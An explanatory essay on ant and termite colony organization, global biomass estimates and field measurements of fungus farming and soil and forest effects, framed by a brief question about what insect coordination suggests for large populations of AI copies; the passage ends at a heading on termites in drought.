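# Ant and termite dominance: what colony organization achieves and what it suggests about large populations of AI copies

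## Ants, termites and what it means to dominate

Ants and termites are insects that live in colonies, some with a few dozen members and some with millions. People used to call termites "white ants", but the two groups are only distantly related. Ants are a family, the Formicidae, which descends from wasps and belongs with wasps and bees in the order Hymenoptera. Termites are a branch of the cockroaches. Social life arose separately in each lineage, and some differences between them still reflect their ancestry. Ant larvae are legless grubs, so adults do nearly all the work. Ant workers are all female, and the males fly out once to mate and then die. Young termites look like small adults and can walk. Termite workers and soldiers come from both sexes in most species, and the queen's mate, the king, stays with her in the nest.

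### How a colony lives

*The Ants* (1990), by Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, divides the life of an ant colony into three stages (chapter 3, available on AntWiki). In the founding stage, a winged virgin queen leaves her mother's nest, mates with one or more males and looks for a place to dig. Most queens die within hours. A large fire ant or leafcutter colony may release hundreds or thousands of queens in less than an hour, but where mature colonies already occupy the area, only one or two may found colonies of their own. A surviving queen usually seals herself in a chamber and feeds her first larvae from her fat and the wing muscles she no longer needs. The few, undersized workers she rears open the nest, forage, feed her and take over the brood, and from then on she does little but lay eggs.

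In the ergonomic stage that follows, the colony turns food into more workers, and in some species into new kinds of worker. After anything from one warm season to five years or more, it enters the reproductive stage and begins to produce new queens and males as well. It then goes back to raising workers. Colony size at maturity varies widely. The fungus-growing ant *Apterostigma dentigerum* produces queens and males with an average of 35 workers, while army ant colonies do not reproduce until they have hundreds of thousands of workers or even a million, and then do so by splitting. Other species bud, which means that a group of workers leaves with a queen and starts a nest close by. If workers from the budded nests do not fight one another, the result can be a supercolony, a network of nests of one species without borders between them.

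A caste is a group of colony members specialized in body or behaviour. The basic castes are queens and workers, and in ants a larva's feeding usually does more than its genes to determine which it becomes. Some species also have soldiers with heavy heads and jaws. In honeypot ants, certain workers fill themselves with liquid food until they cannot move, then hang from the nest ceiling and store it for the colony. In many species, workers also divide labour by age, with the young nursing the brood and the older ones foraging.

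Nobody runs the colony. Aristotle thought a king did, and "queen" replaced "king" after the Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam found that the fertile individual was female. The title is misleading because the queen gives no orders. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), called the arrangement a kind of communistic anarchy and borrowed Solomon's description, "neither guide, overseer nor ruler".

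Order in a colony comes from many local responses. An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on the way home. Nestmates that come across the trail tend to follow it, and those that find food at the end add scent of their own. When the food runs out, the ants stop renewing the trail and it fades. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who studied termites as they rebuilt their nests, named this kind of coordination stigmergy. It works through marks left in the environment instead of direct commands. A pellet of soil that one termite sets down prompts the next termite to add another, and a pillar rises without any termite having a plan of it. Ants and termites also signal to one another directly by touch, vibration and airborne scent. In AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 9*, Hölldobler and Wilson write that even the most surprising properties of a colony depend on means of communication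 between individuals, and that nobody can predict which means a particular species will have evolved.

### Eusociality, and how sterile a worker must be

Biologists class all ants, all termites and some bees and wasps as eusocial, meaning truly social. The usual definition has three criteria: members cooperate in caring for the young, adults of at least two generations live together, and some members breed while others, "more or less sterile", work for them. The entomologist Suzanne Batra coined the word in 1966 for ground-nesting bees whose grown daughters stay to help their mother, and Wilson extended it to the other groups in 1971.

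The words "more or less" have caused most of the trouble. A honeybee worker will almost never leave offspring, whereas a helper on a paper wasp's nest may yet take the nest over. Bernard Crespi and Douglas Yanega proposed in 1995 to reserve the term for societies with irreversible castes, in which some individuals become permanently distinct in behaviour before they mature. Sherman, Lacey and colleagues (1995), in *The eusociality continuum*, rejected any such line as arbitrary. Irreversible helpers, they argued, are just one possible result of unequal breeding, and a definition built on them would cut insects off from the birds and mammals that also raise the young of relatives. They suggested measuring the inequality directly, for instance with an index that two of the four, Hudson Reeve and Laurent Keller, had published in separate papers with other colleagues two years earlier:

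S = (Nₙ + v·N_b) / (Nₙ + N_b)

Here Nₙ is the number of helpers that do not breed, N_b is the number of breeders, and v is the unevenness of lifetime reproduction among the breeders, which runs from 0 when they share equally to 1 when one has all the offspring. S is 0 in a group where everybody breeds equally and 1 in a group with a single breeder. A hypothetical colony of 95 helpers and five equally fertile queens has S = 95/100 = 0.95. Sherman and colleagues expected acorn woodpeckers near the bottom of the scale, naked mole-rats and paper wasps in the middle, and leafcutter ants, honeybees and mound-building termites at the top. These were predictions, because few species had the records of lifetime reproduction the index requires.

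Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, draw on earlier critics to point out a weakness in the index. One female may be the only breeder because she bullies the others out of laying, or because the others have bodies built for work and never mate. The index gives both groups S = 1, although the bullied helpers can still become breeders. Boomsma and Gawne add that species with castes that differ only in behaviour have evolved physical castes, and no lineage is known to have gone back. Workers' ability to breed varies even among termites. According to *Changes of division of labour along the eusociality spectrum in termites*, workers in species that live inside the wood they eat remain totipotent (able to become breeders), while some species that forage outside the nest have sterile workers with fixed tasks.

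Lacey and Sherman (2005), in *Redefining eusociality*, later described the exchange as "ostensibly" semantic. For counting ants and termites it is, because all of them meet the three criteria of 1971. The stricter test matters for explaining how colony life evolved and for deciding which colonies count as superorganisms.

### The colony as an organism

A superorganism is a colony whose members are so specialized and interdependent that it functions, and natural selection acts on it, much as if it were one organism. In a 1910 lecture at Woods Hole, Wheeler argued that the ant colony is "a true organism and not merely the analogue of the person". He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself, and he argued that a colony qualifies in several ways. It keeps its identity, generally resists fusion with other colonies, and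 has a typical adult size. The queens and males correspond to the germ line, the cells that pass on heredity, the workers to the rest of the body, and a newly mated queen to a fertilized egg. The colony can also regenerate. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough fat left will raise new ones. If the queen is removed, a worker will often develop ovaries and start to lay, but because she is unmated, she cannot replace the queen's supply of workers.

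Boomsma and Gawne trace the history of the superorganism idea through more than a century of quotations. Wilson wrote in 1967 that the term had little relevance to research and would probably survive only as a metaphor. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry granted that the analogy had some value but found it of little use in explaining how animals capable of breeding came to give it up. By then other biologists had begun to revive the idea, and in 2009 Hölldobler and Wilson made it the title of a book, *The Superorganism*. The book gives a broad sense, in which any eusocial colony qualifies, and a strict one for advanced colonies with little conflict over breeding. Wilson preferred to set the threshold at the origin of eusociality, while Hölldobler preferred a later stage. Boomsma and Gawne regard the book's versions as incompatible with one another and less precise than Wheeler's,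 which was based on physically distinct castes.

The superorganism concept, used modestly, has been useful in the laboratory. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 1* describes how Wilson would change the proportions of castes in a colony, compare the performance of this "pseudomutant" with that of the intact colony, and reassemble the colony at the end of the day, which nobody can do with a vertebrate and its organs. But the concept does not imply that a colony has a mind or that its members live in harmony. Queens and workers in the Hymenoptera conflict widely over the ratio of sons to daughters and over who produces the males. Bumblebee and yellowjacket workers may kill or abandon their queen near the end of the season, when doing so best serves their own genes. Honeybee workers that emerge while a new queen is replacing their mother develop selfish traits, since the brood they would nurse is worth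 only half as much to them genetically. Boomsma and Gawne conclude from these cases that the absence of conflict cannot be a test of superorganisms. Helanterä (2016) argues in *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies* that members' interests align most fully once breeders and workers differ in body, and that this is when a society becomes a superorganism.

The idea that a colony is an organism fits species with small colonies badly. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann wrote in 1991 that if a paper wasp colony is an organism, its body parts are "elbowing and kneeing each other aside, each vying to become a gonad". Wheeler noted that the most archaic living ants form small colonies whose workers closely resemble the queen, and in some ant species ordinary workers can mate and lay eggs. Sherman and colleagues argue that size should matter because a helper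 in a nest of ten has a fair chance of inheriting the breeding place, so she benefits from staying able to reproduce and competing with her nestmates. In a nest of a hundred thousand she has almost no chance, and she helps her relatives more by having a body specialized for work.

### Five senses of dominance

In *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (1990), Wilson defines success as how long a species and its descendants last, and dominance as abundance great enough to control how living matter and energy are shared out. Most writers use "dominance" more loosely, and their claims about ants shift between at least five meanings that need different evidence.

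The plainest kind of dominance is in mass and numbers. In much-cited measurements from the early 1970s, ants and termites made up about a third of the total mass of animals in one Amazonian rain forest. Sampling can measure this kind of dominance, within wide margins, but it can't show that colony life is the cause, because many kinds of small animals are numerous.

A second meaning of dominance is geographic range. Ants are native to every land area except Antarctica, Iceland, Greenland, Polynesia east of Tonga and a few remote islands. Termites live mostly in warmer countries. But ants are a family of thousands of species, most of which live in far smaller areas than the family as a whole, and some of the widest-ranging species spread in human cargo.

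Ants also displace rivals, largely other ants. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 11* reports hierarchies in which some ant species regularly drive others from contested sites, often in a fixed order of three or more species. The evidence that ants displace other animals is thinner. Ground beetles and spiders become markedly more common on mountains too high for most ants, such as the Sarawaget range of New Guinea above 2,500 metres, but mountaintops differ from valleys in many other ways. Invasions are a better test because an observer can compare the same place before and after ants arrive.

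Dominance can also mean changing the habitat. Ecologists call a species an ecosystem engineer if it changes the physical surroundings on which other species depend. Ants in New England woodland move about as much soil as earthworms do, and in tropical forests they move more. Researchers can measure such effects directly and sometimes check them by removing the ants. But the results are local, and an animal can alter a landscape without gaining any advantage over its neighbours.

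The remaining sense of dominance is power, the ability to decide what happens to other species and to oneself. People breed, fence in, protect and exterminate other animals on purpose. Ants have enormous effects on other species, but no colony decides what should happen to them. In the 1960s and 1970s a colony of pharaoh's ants occupied the whole of Harvard's Biological Laboratories. The university left it alone until somebody noticed worker ants carrying radioactive chemicals out of culture dishes and into the walls, and an extermination campaign followed. Such campaigns can fail, as they have against the red imported fire ant, partly because one colony scatters fertile queens over several kilometres. Being hard to exterminate is a real strength, but it doesn't give ants the power to decide, and neither do their numbers or the amount of soil they move.

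### The question

Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008) quotes Hölldobler and Wilson as writing that social insects have been dominant in mass and ecological impact across most land habitats for at least 50 million years. Each insect has a tiny brain, and none directs the others. Does their success show that coordination among many simple agents can rival the intelligence of individuals, and if so, in which of the five senses of dominance? People ask this about artificial intelligence because a developer can run one trained model as thousands of copies, and because multi-agent systems already divide a task among AI agents that exchange messages and files. If organization did for insects what it seems to have done, a large population of copies might achieve much more than the ability of any one copy would suggest. People have drawn lessons from insects before, about human society.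 The biologist Julian Huxley, who admired Wheeler's account of the ant colony, reviewed those lessons and concluded in 1930 that "almost without exception the moral has been false".

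## Surveys: how many ants and termites there are and what they weigh

All the ants on Earth weigh roughly a fifth as much as all the people, according to surveys published since 2022. Termites weigh several times as much as ants, and the two groups combined weigh about as much as humanity. For years, popular books and news reports repeated that ants alone weigh about as much as people, though hardly anyone had measurements to check the claim.

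Biomass is the total mass of a group of organisms. Researchers report it either as dry mass, which excludes water, or as the mass of carbon, which is about half the dry mass. The usual unit is the megatonne, which is a million tonnes.

### Estimates from the top down

The older method starts with an estimate of all the insects on Earth, assumes some share of them are ants, and multiplies by the weight of an ant. The insect estimate usually came from the entomologist C. B. Williams, who in 1960 calculated about 10¹⁸ insects by applying densities from southeastern England to the world's whole land surface. Williams called this a "questionable occupation" and thought the answer was probably correct only to within two orders of magnitude.

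The ants' share was also a guess. If ants make up 1% of insects, there are 10¹⁶ of them, and at 0.62 milligrams of carbon each they contain about 6 megatonnes. If they make up 10%, the total is 62 megatonnes. In *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, Fayle and Klimes (2022) trace the history of such estimates, which range from 5 to 100 megatonnes of carbon. The first published count, 10¹⁵ ants, appeared in a 1983 children's book that cited unnamed scientists. A 2020 estimate of about 70 megatonnes, which Fayle co-wrote, took the ants' share from only two studies, both in Southeast Asian rain forests that are unusually rich in ants. Fayle and Klimes add that the method treats ants as the same fraction of arthropod life everywhere, although that fraction varies from place to place.

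### Counting from samples up

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) compiled 489 studies, 465 of ants on the ground and 24 of ants in trees. The ground studies used two standard methods. In litter sampling, a collector gathers the dead leaves from a measured patch of ground and extracts the ants, which gives a density per square metre. In pitfall trapping, the collector sinks a container into the soil and counts the ants that fall in. The catch depends on how active the ants are as well as how many there are, so it cannot give a total. The team therefore based its global count on the litter samples, which covered about 26,800 square metres.

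For each biome (a large region with one type of climate and vegetation, such as savanna), the team averaged the litter densities and multiplied by the biome's area. The biomes summed to about 3 quadrillion ants, or 3 × 10¹⁵, foraging on the ground. The team then added ants in the forest canopy, using studies in which researchers blow an insecticide mist into the trees and collect what falls. Neither method catches the ants that stay in the nest. Published colony counts suggested that about 22% of a colony's members forage, so the team multiplied the sum by 100/22 and got 19.8 quadrillion ants, plus or minus 5 quadrillion. The last step used the dry weight of an average worker, 1.24 milligrams, half of it carbon:

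19.8 × 10¹⁵ ants × 0.62 mg = 12.3 megatonnes of carbon (± 3.1)

The total depends heavily on the assumption that foragers make up 22% of a colony, because the samples could not catch the other 78%. If foragers made up 44%, the total would halve. The error of 5 quadrillion covers scatter among the samples but not uncertainty about the 22% or the average weight. Schultheiss and colleagues consider their total conservative because they used the lowest estimate of the share that stays in the nest, and some foragers are always at home. They also left out boreal forests, ants that live entirely underground, the brood, and the queens and males.

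### Weighing everything in the soil

Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, included ants and termites in their estimates for all land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites, centipedes and others). They gathered about 7,000 measurements of mass or numbers per square metre from some 500 sites, averaged them by biome and scaled the averages up to global totals. Ants in soil and litter came to about 25 megatonnes of dry mass (range 10 to 50), and termites to about 100 megatonnes (range 50 to 170).

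Since 12.3 megatonnes of carbon is about 25 megatonnes of dry mass, the two teams seem to agree closely on the total mass of ants. Some of that agreement is luck, because Schultheiss and colleagues estimated 20 quadrillion ants, including those in trees, while Rosenberg and colleagues estimated 50 quadrillion (range 10 to 90) in the soil and litter alone, with a lighter average ant. Multiplying the Rosenberg team's count by its average weight gives 42 megatonnes, which is well above its mass estimate of 25 but within the range for that estimate. Only about half of the team's sites had both counts and masses.

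Rosenberg and colleagues also criticized the average ant weight of 1.24 milligrams. Schultheiss and colleagues had averaged 534 species weighing from 0.004 to 57 milligrams, counting each species once, so a rare, heavy species affected the average as much as a common, light one. Rosenberg and colleagues instead used sites where researchers had both weighed and counted the whole ant community, and got an average of 0.84 milligrams. With that weight, the 19.8 quadrillion ants contain about 8 megatonnes of carbon instead of 12.

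### What the samples miss

Fayle and Klimes consider the 2022 count a great improvement and expect the total to rise. Their main concern is the canopy. At one site in Borneo, researchers who fogged every layer of the trees found 806 ants per square metre, while fogging from the ground found an average of 40. The average for all the tropical and subtropical studies was 55. One site can't represent every tropical forest, but the twentyfold difference suggests that fogging from the ground misses most of the ants.

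Their second concern is the soil. A worldwide study that included ants in the soil as well as the litter found about 1,000 per square metre in tropical forest, while Schultheiss and colleagues had 28 to 58 in the litter. Correcting the litter figures for ants in the nest raises them to roughly 130 to 260, but the worldwide study's figure is still four to eight times higher.

One of their objections would lower the total. People have modified 55% of the world's ice-free land habitats, and ants are generally scarcer in plantations than in forests. Ant researchers have probably preferred less disturbed places, so averages from those places would overstate how many ants now live in a biome.

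Even a careful local survey can miss most of the ants. At one site, Yale Myers, *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* based its figures on ten colonies of one species in large pieces of fallen wood. It left out seven colonies under rocks and fourteen in thinner branches, including the only colonies with more than 1,000 workers. If the other sites were similar, the true numbers could be about three times higher.

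Extrapolating from local densities can also greatly overestimate totals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) repeated a calculation that used local densities to estimate the total mass of 158 mammal species. The result was 55 megatonnes, with about 85% of the mass in ten species, and they judged the implied populations unreasonably large. Ant counts could be too high as well. Schultheiss and colleagues suspect that extreme densities, such as an estimate of 20 million ants per hectare in an Ivory Coast forest, are more likely to be published than ordinary ones.

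### A later figure for termites

Ito (2023), in *Global termite methane emissions have been affected by climate and land-use changes*, modelled the mass of termites as a step towards the methane they give off. The model assigns each type of land a termite density from a table published in 1996, except in the tropics, where density depends on plant growth:

B = 1.21 · e^(0.0008 · GPP)

The estimate relates termite biomass (B, in grams per square metre) to gross primary production (GPP, the grams of carbon that plants fix per square metre in a year). A forest that fixes 2,500 grams of carbon per square metre would hold about 9 grams of termites on the same area. The world total comes to 122 megatonnes of dry mass.

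That total lies within the range of Rosenberg and colleagues, and Ito presents the two as comparable, but the densities behind them differ. Rosenberg and colleagues found about 3 grams of dry mass per square metre in tropical forests for all soil arthropods together, a third of what the formula gives for termites alone. One possible explanation is that Ito's table lists live weights as dry weights. It has 11 grams per square metre for tropical evergreen forest, the same figure that *Termite Ecology in the First Two Decades of the 21st Century* gives as the upper end for live termites across their habitats. If the table does hold live weights and termites are about 70% water, the true total would be nearer 40 megatonnes. Rosenberg and colleagues converted live weights to dry weights before adding them up. Their own estimate fell by a fifth when they allowed for differences in termite numbers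 between continents.

### Against people, livestock and wild animals

Both survey teams take their figures for people, mammals and birds from a 2018 census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, *The biomass distribution on Earth*. The table gives each group's biomass as both carbon and dry mass, taking carbon as half of dry mass. The figures for wild mammals and birds are calculated from the ratios that Schultheiss and colleagues report.

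| Group | Dry mass (megatonnes) | Carbon (megatonnes) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ants | 25 | 12 (9–15) | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Ants in soil and litter | 25 (10–50) | 12.5 (5–25) | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Termites | 100 (50–170) | 50 (25–85) | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| All land arthropods | 300 (100–500) | 150 (50–250) | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| People | 120 | 60 | 2018 census |
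| People and livestock | about 300 | about 150 | 2018 census |
| Wild mammals | about 15 | 7–8 | 2018 census |
| Wild birds | about 4 | about 2 | 2018 census |

Ants and termites together contain about 62 megatonnes of carbon, almost exactly as much as humans, though the ranges allow anything from 30 to 110. Termites make up four-fifths of the total. Livestock contain more than either the insects or humans, at roughly 90 megatonnes. Schultheiss and colleagues report that ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined, by 12 megatonnes to 9 or 10. Using the lower average ant weight from Rosenberg and colleagues would reverse that result.

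Ants make up less than 1% of global animal biomass, though *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies* repeats an older claim of 15–20%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, land arthropods weigh about as much as people and livestock, and also about as much as earthworms, their small relatives the potworms, and roundworms combined. Together, the land arthropods, people and livestock, and worms hold some 450 megatonnes of carbon, of which ants are less than 3%. Marine arthropods weigh about ten times as much as land arthropods, so counting them lowers the ants' share further. Wilson's remark that ants make up "two-thirds of the biomass of all the insects" is also too high, since they are less than a fifth of soil insect biomass. The Amazonian figure of a third for ants and termites together may well be right for that forest, but it doesn't apply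 worldwide.

### Where ants and termites live

Most of the mass is in the tropics. Tropical moist forests and tropical savannas cover 38% of the land where ants live and hold 61% of the ants on the ground. Ant densities in leaf litter there are about twice those in temperate forests and grasslands. Other soil animals are densest at higher latitudes, roundworms in the subarctic and earthworms in temperate regions. The survey of hardwood forests in the eastern United States found a similar pattern, with social insects dominant only in the warmer forests.

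Ants live in colder places than termites do. *Ant Diversity and Community Composition in Alpine Tree Line Ecotones* reports that some ant species live in subarctic conifer forest, on tundra and in alpine grassland above the tree line, although the family as a whole prefers warmth. *The global distribution of known and undiscovered ant biodiversity* (Kass, Guénard and colleagues, 2022) maps 14,328 ant species from almost 1.5 million records and finds the most species per area in the tropics. For 5,168 of them, more than a third, the team had so little data that it could only draw a zone around each place where the ant had been found.

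Ito compared termite records with climate and set the cold limit at an average temperature of −8 °C in the coldest month. That leaves about 93 million square kilometres of possible habitat, some three-fifths of the Earth's land, and excludes northern Eurasia and northern North America. Professional Pest Manager's *The Impact of Climate Change on the Bio-Ecology of Subterranean Termites* cites the termite biologist Paul Eggleton's finding that only a few genera live beyond 40° latitude. The highest record is of *Rugitermes laticollis*, found at 2,700 to 3,600 metres in Ecuador and Bolivia (Scheffrahn 2015, *Global elevational, latitudinal, and climatic limits for termites*). The largest termite family, the Termitidae, arose in African forests and later colonized savannas, where temperatures vary more and less rain falls (Woon, Atkinson and colleagues 2022, *Termites have wider thermal limits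 to cope with environmental conditions in savannas*).

### Mass per species

Ant biomass is divided among more than 14,000 described species, whereas humans are a single species. If those ant species shared the 12.3 megatonnes of carbon equally, each would have about 900 tonnes, spread over some 1.4 trillion ants. That is roughly the carbon in 120,000 people. If most ant species have not yet been described, as many specialists think, the average is lower. Termites have only about 3,000 described species, according to *Termite Species Distribution and Flight Periods on Oahu, Hawaii*, so their average is far higher, about 17,000 tonnes of carbon per species.

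The total masses of individual species must vary enormously around these averages, but nobody has measured them one by one. Domestic honeybees, for example, have a dry mass of about 0.06 megatonnes, which Rosenberg and colleagues calculate from about 100 million hives of 30,000 bees weighing 20 milligrams each. That is more than thirty times the average for an ant species, in large part because people keep bees. The comparison between ants and humanity is between a whole family, whose species fight, rob and eat one another, and a single species. No ant species comes anywhere near the mass of humanity, and the family doesn't act as a unit that could use its combined mass.

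### What a share of the mass can show

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, and that more than 95% of them are mites and springtails, tiny wingless relatives of insects. About one in two hundred is an ant. Mites weigh about as much in total as soil ants, and so do springtails. Neither group has colonies with worker castes, so a group can reach large numbers and a large total mass without such colonies.

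Ants and termites make up a larger share of land arthropod mass than of species. Ants are 1.2% of the species and at least 6% of the mass, and termites, with far fewer species, are about a third of the mass. Social life arose separately in the two lineages, so this is some evidence that colonies help. It isn't strong evidence, because two lineages are a small sample and termites also have gut microbes that let them live on dead wood and grass, which most animals cannot digest. A survey cannot separate the effect of the colony from the effect of the diet.

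Mass does not measure influence either. Fayle and Klimes argue that the lower estimate of ant mass doesn't necessarily make ants less important, partly because their numbers may matter more than their weight. Where ants are more abundant, food disappears faster and the soil changes more. Schultheiss and colleagues note that ants and people each make up a tiny part of the 550,000 megatonnes of carbon in all living things. People are about 0.01% of it, yet they have altered more than half of the ice-free land.

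## Field measurements: fungus farming and the reshaping of soil, forest and savanna

Ecologists measure what ants and termites do as well as how many there are. They track the leaves, wood and gas that pass through a nest, and clear the insects from patches of forest to see what changes. Farming colonies are the easiest to track because most of what they gather goes into a garden.

### How leafcutter ants farm

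About 45 ant species in the genera *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, found in the American tropics and subtropics, live mainly on a fungus that they grow on fresh leaves. The fungus breaks down the leaves' cell walls, which ants cannot digest. It stores nutrients in swollen tips, the gongylidia, which the ants pick, eat and feed to their larvae.

In *The Ants*, Hölldobler and Wilson describe the work in an *Atta* nest as much like an assembly line, in which each step goes to smaller ants than the step before. Medium-sized foragers cut discs out of leaves and carry them home. A worker needs a head about 1.6 millimetres wide to cut an average leaf, and the fungus is tended by workers with heads about 0.8 millimetres wide. The head widths of a young queen's first brood span just that range. The smallest workers, the minims, often ride home on the discs and fend off parasitic flies. The largest, the majors,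 mostly defend the nest.

*Leaf processing behaviour in Atta leafcutter ants* reports that 90% of the cutting happens underground, because each disc has to become many small fragments. Smaller workers chew the fragments to a pulp and mix in droplets of their own faeces. According to *The fungal symbiont of Acromyrmex leaf-cutting ants*, the droplets contain enzymes that the ants swallowed with the fungus and did not digest, so the fungus's own enzymes start breaking down the new leaf before the fungus has grown into it. The ants place the pulp on top of the garden and plant it with tufts of fungus from older parts. Material moves down through the garden over time, so fresh leaf is at the top, most of the gongylidia are in the middle and spent material is at the bottom.

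Minims do most of the pest control. *Enrichment and Broad Representation of Plant Biomass-Degrading Enzymes* distinguishes weeding, in which ants remove dead or contaminated patches of garden, from fungus grooming, in which they filter out the spores of foreign fungi. The most dangerous foreign fungus is *Escovopsis*, a mould that lives in the ants' gardens and attacks the crop. It can overrun a garden within days if the ants are gone. Many *Acromyrmex* workers also have a whitish coat of *Pseudonocardia* bacteria, and in 1999 the biologist Cameron Currie and colleagues reported that these bacteria make antibiotics that inhibit *Escovopsis*. *Atta* workers lack the coat and rely more on antiseptic secretions from their glands. Biologists still disagree about how specifically the antibiotics target *Escovopsis*, since some of them also inhibit other fungi, including the crop.

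Waste is dangerous because it carries the parasite. Most *Atta* species bury it in separate chambers, while *Atta colombica* piles it in heaps outside. Whether an ant handles waste depends more on its age than its size. The ants that do this work tend to be old, and they rarely go back to the garden.

Colonies of *Atta colombica* in Panama collected an average of about 250 kilograms (dry weight) of plant matter in a year, according to *Microbial Community Structure of Leaf-Cutter Ant Fungus Gardens and Refuse Dumps*. A grazing cow eats that much in about a month. *The Dynamics of Plant Cell-Wall Polysaccharide Decomposition in Leaf-Cutting Ant Fungus Gardens* reports more than half a tonne of live vegetation for a large colony, which is much the same amount once dried, because leaves are mostly water.

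It is harder to estimate what share of a forest's leaves the ants cut. Hölldobler and Wilson repeat the entomologist J. M. Cherrett's calculation that *Atta* ants cut 12 to 17% of the leaves that tropical forests produce. This figure depends on colony density, which varies a lot, so it is a poor guide to any particular place. The damage is also uneven within a colony's range, since a colony may use up to half of the plant species around it but takes most of its harvest from a few.

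### Macrotermes, its comb and its mound

Termites of the genus *Macrotermes*, in Africa and Asia, farm a different fungus, *Termitomyces*, on dead plants instead of living ones. Older workers bring in wood, grass and fallen leaves. Younger workers eat this together with *Termitomyces* spores. The mixture passes through them quickly, only partly digested, and they deposit it on top of the comb, a spongy, folded structure made of their droppings. The ecologist Jeppe Aagaard Kristensen, who refereed Farooq's 2026 preprint on termites and carbon, described this as a form of inoculation, since the termites plant the fungus as they build the comb.

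The fungus breaks down lignin, the tough material in wood that few animals can digest, and grows small white nodules. Workers eat the nodules, which supply the spores for the next planting, and later eat the old comb as well, so they throw away much less than leafcutters do. They also suppress competing fungi such as *Xylaria*, which usually grows over a comb within days if the termites are removed.

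A large termite colony and its fungus use a lot of oxygen and produce a lot of carbon dioxide, and the mound above the nest helps exchange these gases with the outside air. In most *Macrotermes* species, the termites live at or below ground level. The tower above them is mostly tunnels, and the outermost tunnels run just under a porous wall.

The well-known account of how the mound works goes back to the Swiss biologist Martin Lüscher, who described "air-conditioned" termite nests around 1960. He proposed that the colony's heat makes air rise through the centre of the mound. The air then sinks through channels near the surface, where it cools and loses carbon dioxide through the wall, and returns to a cellar under the nest. Popular versions describe a chimney that draws in cool air at the base and keeps the nest at a constant temperature, and architects have cited it as a model for buildings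 without conventional air conditioning.

Later measurements give much stronger support to the idea that mounds exchange gas than to the idea that they cool the nest. The physiologist J. Scott Turner injected tracer gas into mounds of *Macrotermes michaelseni* in southern Africa and did not find the steady loop that Lüscher had described. Wind pushed air in and out of the upper tunnels, and that air mixed only partly with the air in the nest. The nest's temperature followed that of the surrounding soil through the seasons, so it was mostly the ground that kept it steady. Hunter King, Samuel Ocko and L. Mahadevan later measured air speeds inside mounds of an Indian relative, *Odontotermes obesus*, and found slow currents that reversed between day and night as the thin outer parts of the mound warmed and cooled faster than its core. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gas exchange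 comes from wind and how much from these daily temperature swings, and the answer probably differs between species and climates. Some West African mounds hold a fairly steady temperature, helped by heat from the colony and its fungus.

Termites produce methane in their guts, and microbes in the mound and galleries consume between 20 and 80% of it before it reaches the air, according to studies cited by Farooq, Pasut and colleagues (2026) in *Ideas and perspectives*. An estimate of termite methane emissions that ignored this could be up to five times too high.

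### Compared with human farming

Ants began farming some 50 million years before people did. They prepare a growing medium, plant, fertilize, weed, use antibiotics, harvest and dispose of waste, in nests that can hold millions of workers. Some have domesticated their crops. *Lessons From Insect Fungiculture* divides farming ants into "lower" and "higher" groups. Most of the lower ants use scraps such as seeds, insect droppings and carcasses to grow fungi that can still live without them. The higher group includes the leafcutters.

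One leafcutter colony handles less plant matter than a cow, but together, the colonies in a region are among its main plant-eaters. Human farmers grow hundreds of crops on every inhabited continent, whereas a leafcutter colony grows one fungus by a method its whole species shares.

Fungus-farming ants can learn to avoid leaves that harm their crop. If researchers treat leaves with a fungicide that harms the fungus but not the ants, foragers carry the leaves in at first, then refuse that plant within a day or so, and may go on refusing it for weeks. The ants learn this within their lifetimes, but it changes only their choice of leaf. Nobody has seen a colony try a new way of composting, compare its yield with that of the old way and keep the better one, or pass such an improvement on to its neighbours. The move from scraps to fresh leaves came through natural selection on the ants and the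 fungus over millions of years. A human farmer, by contrast, can change her method by the next season because she understands why the last harvest failed.

### Taking the ants out of a forest

Observing a nest closely cannot show an ecologist what would happen without it, because other animals might do the same work. Griffiths, Ashton and colleagues (2018), in *Ants are the major agents of resource removal from tropical rainforests*, tested this in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, by examining which animals carry off food that falls to the forest floor.

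The team marked out eight plots of 50 by 50 metres and scattered poisoned bait over four of them, including a 15-metre margin. The number of ants that came to test baits fell by about 90%. Two years after the first poisoning, the team set out dishes of biscuit, sunflower seed and dried fish in all eight plots. Half of the dishes stood in wire cages with one-centimetre mesh, which kept out birds and mammals but let most invertebrates in. After 24 hours the team weighed what was left.

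| Share of food gone after 24 hours | Open dish | Caged dish |
|---|---|---|
| Plots with their ants | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| Plots with ants suppressed | 38.1% | 23.1% |

Ants' share of the total is the drop between the two plots as a fraction of what disappeared when every animal had access:

(80.0 − 38.1) / 80.0 = 52%

By the same calculation, ants took 61% of the food that invertebrates removed from the cages. Other animals did not make up for the loss of ants in the poisoned plots. Flies, crickets, wasps, springtails and harvestmen were about 80% more numerous at test baits there, and cockroaches about 50%, yet much more food was left over. Birds and mammals did not eat more either. Opening the cages to them raised the share of food taken by 20.5 percentage points where ants were present and by 15 points where ants were scarce.

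The evidence is strong for ants and weaker for vertebrates. Bearded pigs wrecked 103 of the 480 dishes, and the team excluded those from the analysis, so the vertebrates' share of about a quarter leaves out much of what the pigs might have taken. The test measured how much food was removed within a day, and the rest would probably have gone eventually, to slower animals or to mould. The biscuit and fish in the dishes were only stand-ins for fallen fruit and dead insects, and all eight plots were in one 42-hectare patch of forest.

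### Termites in a drought

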